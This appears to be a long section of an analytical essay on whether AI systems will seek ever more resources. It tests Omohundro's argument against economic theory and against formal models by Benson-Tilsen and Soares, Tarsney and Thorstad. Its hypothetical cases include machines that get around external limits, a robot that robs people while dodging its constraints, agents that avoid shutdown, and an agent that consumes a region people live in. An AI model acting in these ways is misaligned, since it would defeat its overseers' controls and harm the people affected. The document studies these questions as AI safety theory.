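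### When extra resources do harm

The proof that v never falls assumes that an agent with a larger stock can still carry out all its old plans with the same results, which is not always true.

Storing or removing extra resources may take time or money. Suppose the robot has ten hours a day, plays one game an hour and wins them all. A supplier then dumps three tonnes of scrap steel in its workshop, and the robot has to spend an hour hauling away each tonne before it can use the room, so it wins seven games that day instead of ten. Energy can be a burden too, although it is one of Omohundro's four basic resources. Operators of large power plants sometimes pay customers to take surplus electricity, because shutting a plant down and starting it again would cost more.

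Other agents may also react to what an agent owns. The robot that is certain of the ten wins it wants has an expected utility of 1. If somebody leaves a chest of gold in its workshop, and this creates a 2% chance that burglars will wreck the robot before it has played, its expected utility falls to 0.98. Throwing the gold away will help only if the burglars learn that it is gone.

Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg found a market in which owning more of a good hurts a trader through its effect on prices. One trader owns 20 units of a first good and another owns 10 units of a second. After they trade, the first trader has 4 units of the first good and 2 of the second. If she destroys half her stock before the market opens, the price of what remains rises so much that she ends up with 5 units of each. Starting with 20 units therefore leaves her worse off than starting with 10, unless she can destroy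 the surplus in time. The proof avoids this problem by holding prices fixed.

Extra resources need not harm an agent whose goal is to use little. If the agent's utility is −x, where x is the energy it uses, it can leave a gift of energy untouched, so v(r) = 0 for every r. The result fails only if merely having the energy counts against the goal and giving it away does not undo the damage. For example, an engineer might instruct a machine to keep the total amount of energy it ever controls as low as possible. Each unit that came under its control would then permanently lower its utility, and v(r) would be −r.

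These exceptions are fairly narrow. An agent that can turn down an offer has a kind of free disposal in advance, so resources mostly harm it when they arrive uninvited or have hidden drawbacks. An agent with an open-ended goal may also want resources that take moderate effort to store. If a tonne of steel takes an hour to store but lets the chess player with no limit on its desired wins win a hundred extra games, the player will want the steel.

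### Taking a free gift

Suppose somebody offers an agent a free extra unit of energy with no hidden drawbacks. Free disposal alone implies that the agent has no reason to refuse, but it may have no reason to accept either, since v(r + 1) could equal v(r). Weakly monotone preferences add only that the agent would be no worse off even if it had to use the energy.

A globally non-satiated agent might not care about a gift of one unit. For example, a robot that counts only finished games wouldn't care about a unit that covers only half a game. But such an agent would accept some larger gift. A locally non-satiated agent with continuous utility, facing positive prices, accepts any gift, however small.

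An agent that can already reach a satiation point is indifferent between taking the energy and leaving it. Either choice would be rational, so the theory does not predict which it will make.

If collecting the energy involves any effort or risk that the agent minds, the satiated agent is no longer indifferent and declines it. An agent that still gains from more resources weighs the gain against the effort and risk. For a robot already certain of its ten wins, even a one-in-a-million chance of being shut down would be reason enough not to break into a second computer.

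## Why economists assume non-satiation

Most economics textbooks assume that no consumer ever has enough, which rules out a robot that turns down a second computer. Allouch and Le Van (2008), in *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers*, call non-satiation "seemingly innocuous" and note that economists have studied it much less than their other assumptions about consumers. They doubt that it describes people, since "any moderately greedy person will testify to their occasional satiation".

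Economists keep the assumption of non-satiation mainly because it shortens important proofs. The assumption also has a reasonable factual defence, but that defence relies on how people use money and does not apply to every machine.

### Spending the whole budget

Non-satiation guarantees Walras's law, the result that consumers spend everything they have. In an online discussion, *Question about local non satiation*, the economist Geoffrey Jehle (2002) wrote that the purpose of local non-satiation is to be the weakest requirement that, together with continuity, puts the consumer's choice on the budget line and not inside it. On this account, economists chose the axiom because it lets them prove this result.

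Jehle's example shows that a consumer can satisfy the axiom while wanting almost nothing. Suppose a consumer dislikes two goods, with utility −(x + y). Like the agent that wants as little energy as possible, this consumer fails the axiom only at zero. But if we lower the utility of having nothing to −1, the axiom holds, because a tiny amount of either good is now better than having nothing. The consumer then wants as little as possible without having nothing, so there is no best bundle, because half of any tiny amount is better. Only the continuity axiom rules this case out.

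Walras's law helps economists because it connects markets. Suppose people can buy only chess books and electricity, each at a price of 1. If everyone spends everything, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they own. If they want 6 more books than exist, they must want 6 fewer units of electricity than exist. Prices that balance the book market therefore balance the electricity market too. If a satiated consumer leaves 4 unspent, however, the book market can balance while 4 units of electricity go unsold.

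Economists usually rely on Walras's law when they prove that an *equilibrium* exists, meaning a set of prices at which people want to buy exactly what is available. *On the fundamental theorems of general equilibrium* (Maskin and Roberts, 2008) proves existence from a weaker condition: whenever markets fail to balance, demand exceeds supply for at least one good and does not exceed it for at least one other. Consumers in the paper's model are still insatiable, though. The law fails there because people's incomes need not match the value of what they own.

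### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem states that every market equilibrium is *efficient*, which means that no rearrangement of the goods would help somebody without harming somebody else. It is the standard formal argument for markets, and Maskin and Roberts call it "mathematically virtually trivial". The proof imagines a rearrangement that helps somebody and harms nobody, then adds up what it would cost at the equilibrium prices:

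1. Anyone whom the rearrangement helps would receive a bundle that costs more than their income. Otherwise they would have bought it already.
2. Everyone else would receive a bundle that costs at least as much as their income. If it cost less, then by local non-satiation they would strictly prefer some nearby bundle that they could also afford. That bundle would be better than the one they bought, so they would not have bought their best.
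3. The new bundles together therefore cost more than everyone's income combined. But they consist of the same goods as before, and the value of those goods is everyone's income combined. This is a contradiction, so no such rearrangement exists.

Only the second step uses non-satiation, and without it the theorem is false. A market with a single good gives a counterexample. A holds 15 units and gets utility min(x, 10) from x units, while B holds 5 units and gets utility x. At any positive price, B can afford only the 5 units it already has. A is equally happy with any amount from 10 to 15, so keeping all 15 is optimal, and not trading is an equilibrium. Yet moving 5 units from A to B would leave A's utility at 10 and raise B's from 5 to 10.

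At a price of 1, B's new bundle costs 10, which is 5 more than its income. A's new bundle also costs 10, but that is 5 less than A's income, which the second step rules out. The two differences cancel, so there is no contradiction. A keeps 5 units it has no use for because nothing in the model gives it a reason to part with them, not because it is greedy.

### Markets with satiated traders

Satiation can also leave a market with no equilibrium. If A's utility is instead −(x − 10)², so that A wants exactly 10 units, and nobody can throw anything away, no price clears the market. At any positive price, A wants 10 units and B can afford 5, which leaves 5 unsold. At a price of zero, B wants an unlimited amount, and a negative price would pay B to take even more. *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices* (Drèze and Aumann, 1986) describes the general problem. Whatever the prices, some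 traders may reach satiation before they have used up their budgets, and no other trader can spend the money they leave.

Their solution is to share out the unspent money as *dividends*. If each trader in the example receives a dividend worth 5 units, A can afford 20 but still takes 10, while B can now afford 10 and takes all 10. The market balances, and the outcome is efficient. According to *Indivisible goods and fiat money*, Drèze and Müller introduced this kind of equilibrium in 1980 for markets with fixed prices, and Kajii showed in 1996 that dividends work like paper money that nobody values for itself. If A and B each receive five banknotes, B pays its five for 5 of A's units, and A accepts because it doesn't want those units. A ends up with 10 units and ten notes that it will never spend.

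Dividends, however, permit too many outcomes. Drèze and Aumann point out that every efficient outcome can be supported by some combination of prices and dividends. To narrow the possibilities, they used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that rewards participants according to what they add, on average, to the groups they might join. They proved that in markets with many small traders, every outcome consistent with this rule comes from dividends that are never negative and do not depend on the traders' utilities. Traders with a wider range of possible trades receive larger dividends.

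Allouch and Le Van object that somebody has to hand out the dividends, which is costly and doesn't fit well with a decentralized market. They found that, given some technical assumptions, a market needs no dividends if every trader who can reach satiation through trade would also be satiated by some amount too large to obtain that way. An agent with utility min(x, 10) meets this condition in a market with 20 units, because 25 units would satisfy it just as well as 10, but the agent that wants exactly 10 does not. In the first case, however, the equilibrium that the condition guarantees is the wasteful one in which A keeps all 15 units, so the condition ensures that an equilibrium exists but not that it is efficient.

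In some applications, economists cannot assume satiation away. Mas-Colell (1992), in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences*, mentions a market in which people trade probabilities of receiving indivisible objects, where nobody can want more than a 100% chance of the object they like best. McLennan (2020), in *Efficient Disposal Equilibria of Pseudomarkets*, discusses using such markets to allocate university courses.

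Three students are competing for one seminar place and two lecture places. Each starts with a one-third chance of the seminar and a two-thirds chance of the lecture, and they can trade these chances. The first two prefer the seminar and the third prefers the lecture. If a seminar place costs more than a lecture place, the first two can't afford a better chance at the seminar, while the third trades for a guaranteed lecture place. The students then want 2⅓ lecture places when there are only two, and a third of the seminar place is left unclaimed. If the seminar costs the same or less, the first two both want a guaranteed seminar place, but there is only one. No prices can therefore make demand match supply.

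Mas-Colell's remedy is to give the satiated person's unspent income to the others. If the seminar costs 1 and the lecture is free, the third student's one-third chance of the seminar is worth ⅓, and she has no use for the money. Splitting it equally gives the other two ⅙ each, so they can each afford a one-half chance of the seminar, and every place is taken.

McLennan also requires that people reach their level of utility at the lowest possible cost. This thrift repairs the second step of the welfare proof. In the market with one good, A can get a utility of 10 from 10 units, so a thrifty A would not hold on to 15. The welfare theorem therefore holds even for satiable consumers if they are thrifty and somebody redistributes what they save. Thrift is a much more modest assumption than insatiability, because it gives an agent a reason to use less but no reason to acquire more. In Omohundro's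 terms, it belongs with the efficiency drive.

### What purchases reveal

Economists cannot observe utility directly, so they test the theory of the rational consumer against records of what people buy. Suppose a shopper buys 3 apples and 1 loaf in a week when apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 1 apple and 3 loaves. She spends $7 each week, though the other basket would have cost only $5.

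These choices are inconsistent only if the extra $2 could have bought something she wanted. In that case, she must strictly prefer the first basket, because in the first week she could have bought the second basket and used the remaining $2 to improve it. By the same reasoning, the second week's purchase shows that she strictly prefers the second basket. But if she is indifferent between the baskets, her choices are consistent. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) notes that a consumer who is indifferent among all bundles could have made any set of purchases. Without some assumption like non-satiation, then, no record of purchases could count against the theory.

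Assuming non-satiation gives economists an exact test of whether preferences could explain a consumer's purchases. A chosen bundle is *revealed preferred* to another if the other cost no more at the time, and strictly so if the other cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, which Hal Varian named in 1982, forbids any cycle of these comparisons that contains a strict one. Sydney Afriat had proved the main theorem in 1967, that a finite record of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some locally non-satiated preferences could explain it. Whenever such preferences exist, the record can also be explained by a continuous utility function that always rises as the quantity of any good rises.

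A consumer can be consistent without always wanting more, and the theorem does not show otherwise. Suppose a robot needs 10 units of energy a day and has no use for any more. It buys them from the cheaper of two suppliers. On Monday the suppliers charge 1 and 2 per unit, so it buys from the first. On Tuesday they charge 2 and 1, so it buys from the second. Its purchases satisfy the axiom, because on each day the other day's purchase would have cost 20 instead of 10.

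Afriat's method constructs a utility function from such a record. It gives the purchase on each day t a utility uₜ and a positive weight λₜ, which stands for the value of extra money that day, and then sets

U(x) = the smallest, over all days t, of uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x on day t − amount spent on day t)

The numbers must satisfy a set of inequalities, which ensure that each day's purchase gets exactly its own uₜ. For the robot, we can set both utilities to 10 and both weights to 1. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts from the two suppliers, the formula becomes

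U(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂)

Anything that costs 10 or less on either day has a utility of at most 10, and both of the robot's purchases have a utility of exactly 10, so the function explains them. Afriat's construction makes the function keep rising as quantities increase, even though the robot never wants more than 10 units.

The test cannot detect the difference because it treats the amount spent as the whole budget. If the record also showed that the robot left 990 of its 1,000 in the bank every day, we could judge much better whether it was satiated.

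Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, show that thrift can replace non-satiation here too. If a consumer has a continuous utility function, and each purchase is the cheapest way to reach the utility it provides, then the purchases satisfy the axiom. They consider thrift a reasonable standard for most real data. For example, a researcher may see only what someone buys at the grocery store, where a sensible shopper spends no more than she needs to because she can spend the savings elsewhere.

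This also gives a clear meaning to the most common measure of inconsistency, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. The shopper with the apples and loaves scores 5/7, or about 0.71. Even under the utility function most favorable to her, as long as she always wants more, she could have reached the same utility for about 29% less in at least one week. Because the index measures waste, a high score for a person or a language model is evidence of efficient spending, but only weak evidence about whether a larger budget would be welcome.

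### Gossen's two laws

Earlier economists took it for granted that people could have enough of a thing. In 1854 Hermann Heinrich Gossen published a book that hardly anyone read at the time, but later economists drew two laws from it. The first is that the pleasure we get from more of the same thing declines until we reach satiety. The second is that people who cannot satisfy all their wants do best to divide their means so that the last bit they devote to each want gives the same pleasure.

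The second law is Omohundro's Resource Balance Principle, a rule for dividing a fixed stock of resources among a system's parts. In his Summit talk, Omohundro applied it to the space for the heart and lungs in the human body, and to memories. By this rule, a system should store a lesson about tigers in full, compress less important memories, and forget those that will never help it make a decision.

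An example with invented numbers shows what the first law adds. Suppose a heart of size a contributes 20a − a² to the body's utility, and lungs of size b contribute 30b − b². A little extra space is then worth 20 − 2a per unit in the heart and 30 − 2b in the lungs. Both values fall steadily as the organs grow, as they did in Gossen's diagrams. With 15 units of space, the best division is 5 for the heart and 10 for the lungs, where extra space is worth 10 per unit in either organ. With 25 units, the best division is 10 and 15, and extra space is worth nothing in either, so a designer with 30 units would leave 5 empty.

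At 25 units the two gains are still equal because both are zero, so the designer can follow the balance principle and not want more space. Gossen's first law covers this case, but Omohundro's principle has no counterpart to that law.

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall called the limit on each separate want the law of satiable wants, but he added that the variety of wants is endless. He could therefore accept that people get enough of each good, such as bread, coats or candles, without concluding that anyone would run out of things they wanted to buy.

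The mathematician Frank Ramsey went further. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, and refused to count the enjoyment of later generations for less than that of the present one. This creates a technical problem, because total enjoyment over an endless future may be infinite under many different plans, which leaves no way to rank them. Ramsey therefore assumed a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. In its simplest form, his rule is

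saving × the value of a little extra consumption = the shortfall from Bliss

If a nation consuming c has enjoyment −(10 − c)², it reaches Bliss, which is 0, at a consumption of 10. The shortfall from Bliss is (10 − c)² and the marginal enjoyment from consumption is 2(10 − c), so the nation should save the first divided by the second, or (10 − c)/2. It saves 3 when it consumes 4, saves 1 when it consumes 8, and stops saving at 10. Ramsey also allowed for cases in which enjoyment approaches Bliss forever without reaching it, or in which production sets the limit and people would still like more. In all of these cases his proof required a ceiling on enjoyment, whereas the welfare theorem requires consumers who are never satisfied, and economists have been willing to assume either when their proofs required it.

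John Maynard Keynes predicted satiety in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, and thought people might then work 15 hours a week. He distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from the need to feel superior to them, which he thought might well be insatiable.

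Incomes have risen much as Keynes expected, but full-time workers in rich countries still work far more than 15 hours. This is some evidence that people aren't easily satiated, though they may also work for status or because they like their jobs. Research on target earning is less informative. Colin Camerer and colleagues reported in 1997 that New York taxi drivers tended to stop earlier on days when they were earning well, as if they had a daily target. Henry Farber, with far more complete trip records, found in 2015 that drivers generally worked longer when fares were good. Even a driver who goes home early may prefer an evening off to more money, which is compatible with non-satiation. All of this evidence is about people, so it doesn't show what a machine with a written goal would do.

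### The case for the assumption

The lecture notes *GE Notes* accurately describe local non-satiation as "a weak assumption that rules out bliss points". The assumption allows a consumer to be sick of bread and indifferent to cars, as long as they always want a little more of something.

An example in the survey by Dziewulski and colleagues shows the effect of adding one such good. A consumer has $3 and can buy two kinds of item, in whole units only, with utility equal to the number of items. When they cost $3 and $2, he buys the first kind. When the prices are reversed, he buys the second. Both times he pays a dollar more than he needs to, because the dollar he would save is not enough for another item. If he can also buy any amount of another good, and always wants more of it, he will pick the cheaper item and spend the remaining dollar on that good. The survey describes a proof that with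 one divisible good of this kind, purchases of all the other goods satisfy Afriat's condition, whatever the consumer thinks of them and even if the researcher never observes the divisible good.

Money serves this purpose very well for people, who can save it for old age, leave it to their children or give it to a cause. The lecture notes *Advanced Microeconomics* similarly describe Walras's law as more reasonable if a consumer's wealth means wealth over a lifetime. Someone who leaves a shop with cash left over may want nothing more from the shop, but seldom has enough of everything the cash could buy later. Non-satiation is therefore a good approximation for people who can save money, and economists are right not to worry about it much.

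The approximation depends on people having what Marshall called an endless variety of wants. A robot whose utility function counts chess wins up to ten has only one want, and ten wins satisfy it. It has no heirs or favourite charity to provide for, and it cares about its old age only as time to play chess. Once the ten wins are certain, the economists' defence applies only if the utility function also includes something else that the robot always wants more of.

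## From "more never hurts" to "more is always wanted"

Omohundro gave two reasons for premise 3: almost any goal requires some resources, and a machine can leave unused whatever it doesn't need. His case does not depend on machines having the endless variety of wants that Marshall thought people have. But neither reason shows whether a machine that already has enough will want more.

### Four versions of the premise

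Omohundro restated the premise each time he presented the argument. This table compares what he said resources do for goals with what he concluded about machines.

| Year | What more resources do | What machines will do |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Help a system "if its goals are improved by having more resources" | "intrinsically want more stuff" |
| 2008 | Help "for almost all goals" | Want to acquire space, time, free energy and matter |
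| 2012 | Never lower the utility that a system can reach | Have a drive to acquire resources rapidly |
| 2013 | "Usually" allow better outcomes | "be motivated to acquire more resources" |

The right-hand column lacks the qualifications in the middle one. At the Singularity Summit, Omohundro introduced all four drives under the condition quoted in the table, but dropped that condition when he came to acquisition. "Intrinsically" is also an odd word, because he then explained that the systems want matter and energy in order to meet their goals more effectively. That reason is instrumental, and it no longer applies once extra matter and energy stop helping.

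In Memphis, Omohundro added that a machine would not particularly care whom it hurt while getting resources. This may well be true of the chess robot, but such indifference would only remove a restraint on taking resources, without giving the robot a motive to take them.

The 2013 wording is the easiest to defend. Omohundro wrote that "in general" systems will want more resources. If we read this as another "usually", the argument is consistent, but we can't use it to predict anything about a particular machine until we know whether its goal is one of the usual ones.

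In the 2012 chapter, Omohundro moves from the weak claim to the strong one. He first says only that utility never falls as resources grow, which follows from free disposal alone. He then says that the drives arise from this relationship, and soon afterwards that acquiring resources helps an agent further its goals. But a function that never falls can be flat, as v(r) is for the robot that already has enough energy for its ten wins.

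### How much computing is enough

Elsewhere in the same chapter, Omohundro describes a case in which more resources eventually stop helping. He considers the best machine one could build with a given amount of computing power. Its expected utility rises with computing power until it can carry out the fully rational calculation, then stays constant, because more computing can't improve a choice that is already the best.

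He also estimates the size of that calculation. If a machine has S possible sensations and A possible actions at each of N moments, a straightforward search takes roughly N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps. With two sensations, two actions and ten moments, that is about 10 million steps, which a phone can do in well under a second. With 50 moments, the search takes about 6 × 10³¹ steps, and a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about two million years. So on hard problems, a machine may never get near the ceiling.

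On easy problems, a machine can get the best possible result without computing anything. In one of Omohundro's examples, an agent moves along a row of positions with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right. It does best by always moving left, so it has nothing to compute.

This ceiling applies only to computing power, with the machine's goal and surroundings held fixed. More matter or energy might make possible outcomes that more computation could not. A machine that has found the best way to turn its steel into paperclips could still make more of them with more steel. So the example doesn't refute premise 3, but it shows that Omohundro accepted that the value of a basic resource can level off.

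### Limits on means and limits on ends

Omohundro told the Summit audience that machines would be under pressure to acquire more resources, even if their goals had "built-in limits for resource usage". Whether he was right depends on what the designers limit.

A robot that wants to win as many games as possible might have an external control that is meant to stop it from using more than 100 units of energy. If its utility function still counts every win, another unit of energy would raise its utility, so it has a reason to get around the control. Omohundro gives a similar example in the 2012 chapter. Designers try to stop a robot from robbing people at cash machines by giving it a strong aversion to being within ten feet of one. The robot still wants money, so it stands ten feet away and robs people there. If the designers also make it averse to taking things by force, it might hire someone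 else to do so.

A robot whose utility stops rising at ten wins has no unmet desire for its designers to contain once it has the 20 units of energy it needs. Omohundro's reply therefore succeeds against limits on the means a machine may use, but not against limits on what it ultimately wants.

By 2012 Omohundro was drawing much of this distinction himself. He warned that a machine whose desires conflict with its constraints will look for ways around them, and thought it much better to build machines that want to obey them. He also suggested starting with machines whose values allow them to run only on particular hardware, for a fixed time and with a fixed energy budget. He expected these machines to be safe, though less powerful and less able to deal creatively with surprises. This expectation is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that the pressure to acquire would always remain.

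### What "almost all goals" would have to mean

Read charitably, premise 3 is a generalization about goals that allows exceptions. Omohundro didn't need it to be true of every goal. If more resources help with 95% of the goals machines are likely to have, then someone who predicts that a machine will want more resources will usually be right.

But to establish a figure like that, one has to know which goals to count, how much weight to give each, and what the machines already have. Consider an endless list of goals: make one paperclip, make two, make three, and so on. A machine with enough steel for a million paperclips can achieve only the first million goals, so with almost any goal on the list it would want more steel. This is true however much steel it has, yet every goal is satiable because a finite amount of steel is enough to achieve it. "Almost all goals" could therefore justify predicting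 that machines will start to gather resources, but not that they will never stop. People also don't choose goals at random from endless lists. Someone who orders a thousand paperclips probably has a use for about a thousand.

On the other hand, complicated goals support Omohundro's argument, because a single open-ended want can keep v(r) rising. If a machine wants 20 things, and each has an independent 90% chance of being something it can get enough of, it has only about a 12% chance of being able to get enough of all 20. A designer who wants a satiable machine therefore has to make every part of its goal satiable.

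The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives "most goals" an exact meaning. He considers an agent whose utilities for a finite list of outcomes are drawn at random. Shuffling the utilities among the outcomes must give an equally likely result. The draw must not rule out any assignment of utilities, and it must have no chance of making the agent like every outcome equally.

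Tarsney proves that if one situation offers all the options of another plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the one with more options. This resembles premise 3, but most of the agents may have no reason for their choice. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and an agent can already secure A or B. An extra unit of energy would let it secure C as well. If no two outcomes have the same utility, one third of random agents like C best, so they want the energy. The other two thirds like A or B best, so they are indifferent to it. Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random, so half of them take the energy too. Two thirds of all agents therefore take it, but only one third gain from it.

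Tarsney also proves a stronger result for situations that extend an agent's options in every direction. For instance, extra energy might raise the agent's chance of getting whichever outcome it chooses from 80% to 90%. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would then want the energy. But a satiated agent can't be in this position, because it is already certain to get its favorite outcome. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may extend an agent's options this way, but he concedes that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

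In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, another philosopher, David Thorstad (2026), doubts that counting goals helps much in predicting what an actual agent will do. He examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who also shuffled rewards among the possible states of a small world. They found that keeping options open tends to be the best policy under most shufflings. A machine that has been shut down has no options left, so most of the shuffled agents avoid shutdown. Thorstad describes an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. This agent chooses to shut down because it acts on its own values, even though many of the agents produced by shuffling those values would choose otherwise.

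The count also depends on how one describes the world. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland. If that is right, the danger has an easy remedy. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states was also a poor guide to whether agents would avoid shutdown.

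These objections are strongest when we know something about a machine's goal, as a designer does after writing "win ten games" into its utility function. If we know nothing about the goal, Tarsney's random agent is a reasonable place to start.

Thorstad also distinguishes between claiming that something would help an agent and claiming that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In his case, those values have to outweigh a real use for the money, whereas a satiated robot would have no motive for the robbery even if it had no scruples.

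### The analogy with corporations

Omohundro told the Summit audience that they could look at American corporations to see what such machines would be like. He said corporations have a mandate to maximize profit, "with the only goal being acquisition". He also mentioned *The Corporation*, a documentary that applies a psychiatric manual to companies and concludes that many of them behave like sociopaths.

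The comparison shows what can happen when an agent has an open-ended goal that leaves out everything else people care about, but it can't show that machines in general will have such goals. A company that exists to maximize profit seeks money for its own sake, so by definition it always seeks more, whereas the chess robot seeks money only as a means to its goal.

Even a perfect profit maximizer doesn't want more of every resource. If a machine tools company can earn 20*a* − *a*² in revenue from *a* machines that cost 4 each, the eighth machine adds 5 to its revenue and a ninth would add only 3. The company therefore buys eight and makes a profit of 64. It would still like a larger profit, but buying a ninth machine at that price would reduce its profit to 63.

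Some corporations also have goals they can finish. The residents of a town might set up a nonprofit company to restore an old bridge, then dissolve the company when the work is done. It could hire people, raise money and sign contracts like any other company, but it would have no reason to keep raising money after the bridge reopened.

Competition gives the analogy some further support. Companies that stop growing may lose customers or be taken over by rivals, so the large companies we see will tend to be acquisitive, whatever their founders wanted. The same could happen to machines that had to compete to survive. But this would result from selection among many machines, and it doesn't apply to a single chess robot whose owner pays for its electricity.

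### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. They wanted to know whether a powerful machine would leave alone a part of the universe it didn't care about, such as the part where people live.

The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent has allocated to it. An action may use up resources, give them back or produce new ones. The agent keeps any resources it doesn't allocate, without penalty, so the model includes free disposal. The agent can also halt, which requires no resources.

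The agent's utility depends only on how the universe ends up, and is a sum with one term for each region. The agent knows what every plan will lead to and picks one with the highest utility. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that produces new resources and returns whatever it uses. A *free lunch* needs no resources to start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Their formal definition is slightly stricter because every step must return the resources it uses, so the example fits only if building the panels and collecting the energy count as a single step.

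### What the theorems assume

Theorem 1 concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. Suppose the agent has a best plan, the region offers a cheap lunch, and the plan leaves enough resources free to start that cheap lunch. Then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.

The proof adds the cheap lunch to the original plan. The lunch uses only spare resources and returns them, so the agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere. The agent doesn't care what happens in the region, so the new plan has the same utility as the old one and is also a best plan. If the lunch is free, the agent needs no spare resources, and the result holds whatever the agent values in the other regions.

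In this proof, the agent gains nothing from the lunch. Theorem 1 formalizes the claim that more never hurts, and it allows that other best plans may not touch the region.

Theorem 2 has a much stronger conclusion: *every* best plan takes resources from the region. It needs one further assumption, that those resources would allow a strictly better outcome elsewhere. If r is what the agent has without the region and e is what the region would add, this means that

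v(r + e) > v(r)

A plan that takes nothing from the region can achieve at most v(r) elsewhere, and some plan that uses the region achieves more. Since the agent is indifferent to what happens in the region, no plan that takes nothing from it can be best.

In consumer theory, non-satiation guarantees that inequality. Benson-Tilsen and Soares need the inequality only for the particular amounts r and e, which is less than economists usually assume, but they state it as a condition rather than derive it from the agent's rationality. The theorem is correct, but it shows only that an agent will take resources it can use to do better, not that every agent can always use more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

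Their informal summary is less careful. They write that resources are never detrimental and have positive value if the agent's best strategy requires them, and they conclude that the agent will take them "unless it has a specific incentive" not to. But an agent may have no incentive either way. Theorem 1 covers that case but doesn't settle what the agent will do.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burned. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit. It can also flip one bit in each region, from 0 to 1 or back, which uses one unit of energy. Its utility is the number of ones at the end, weighted by region.

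Suppose the agent gives one region a weight of zero and cares about the others. If the other regions start with at least as many zeros as that region has bits, every best plan burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

A universe with two four-bit regions, a workshop and a garden, shows why. The agent starts with no energy and cares only about the workshop, which starts as 0000. If it leaves the garden alone, it can burn two bits in the workshop and use the energy to flip the other two, which gives it two ones. If it instead burns all four bits in the garden, it can flip every bit in the workshop and finish with four ones.

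In a capped version of the example, the agent's utility is the number of ones in the workshop, *up to a maximum of two*. This version does not come from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, but it fits their model, which lets a region's utility be any function of its state. The table shows the highest utility the agent can reach for each number of bits it burns in the garden.

| Garden bits burned | Utility if every one counts | Utility capped at two |
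|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

Without the cap, the agent must burn the whole garden to reach its highest utility, as Theorem 2 predicts. With the cap, it can reach its highest utility without the garden. The garden's energy then doesn't allow a strictly better outcome, so Theorem 2 no longer applies. Theorem 1 still applies because burning a bit requires no energy, which makes it a free lunch. So at least one best plan burns part of the garden, but the agent does equally well however many bits it burns there, even if it burns none.

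A cap protects the garden only if the agent can reach the cap without burning any of the garden. If the maximum were three, the workshop alone would not be enough, so every best plan would burn at least two of the garden's bits. The agent would then be indifferent to whether the other two burned.

### Indifference is not restraint

With the cap at two, the agent has no reason either to burn the garden or to spare it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares deliberately leave open which of its best plans an agent will choose. If the agent picks at random, so that every combination of burned and unburned bits in the garden is equally likely, it leaves the whole garden intact one time in 16. If the garden had 100 bits, the agent would almost certainly burn some of them.

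Requiring the agent to choose the plan with the fewest actions wouldn't necessarily protect the garden either. To make two ones, the agent has to burn two bits and flip two, and the number of actions is the same whether it burns bits in the workshop or the garden. The rule would at least stop it from burning more than two. If the workshop had started with two ones, the shortest plan would be to do nothing, which would leave the garden untouched.

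So Omohundro's remark that a machine need not care whom it hurts matters even for a machine with no use for more resources. The agent gains nothing by burning the garden, but that alone would give the people who live there little reason to feel safe.

A satiated agent, however, needs much less incentive to hold back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove in a third theorem that an agent that cares slightly about the region still takes resources from it if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to the agent. Suppose the agent values each unburned bit in the garden at 0.01, so an intact garden is worth 0.04. The uncapped agent burns the whole garden because doing so gains it 2 in the workshop, while the capped agent would gain nothing and leaves the garden alone. To protect the garden from the uncapped agent, its designers would have to make it value each unburned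 bit there at more than 0.5.

When an agent's main goal leaves it indifferent, very small preferences decide what it does, and this same sensitivity can also harm the garden. If a mistake in the utility function gave the capped agent 0.01 for every burned bit there, it would burn all four.

This also affects Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main conclusion. They argue that anyone who expects a powerful machine to leave people alone must show that the Earth's resources would not be worth the effort of taking them. They find this implausible, since each square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. The challenge is reasonable if the machine has an open-ended goal, although people dispute how much plentiful resources elsewhere would change the answer. But the sunlight isn't worth even a little effort to a machine that already has enough.

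Benson-Tilsen and Soares also discuss machines that accept any plan whose utility passes a threshold, an idea they trace to Herbert Simon in 1956. They object that a machine could pass the threshold by building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal for it. The threshold gives the machine no reason to prefer a modest plan that also passes.

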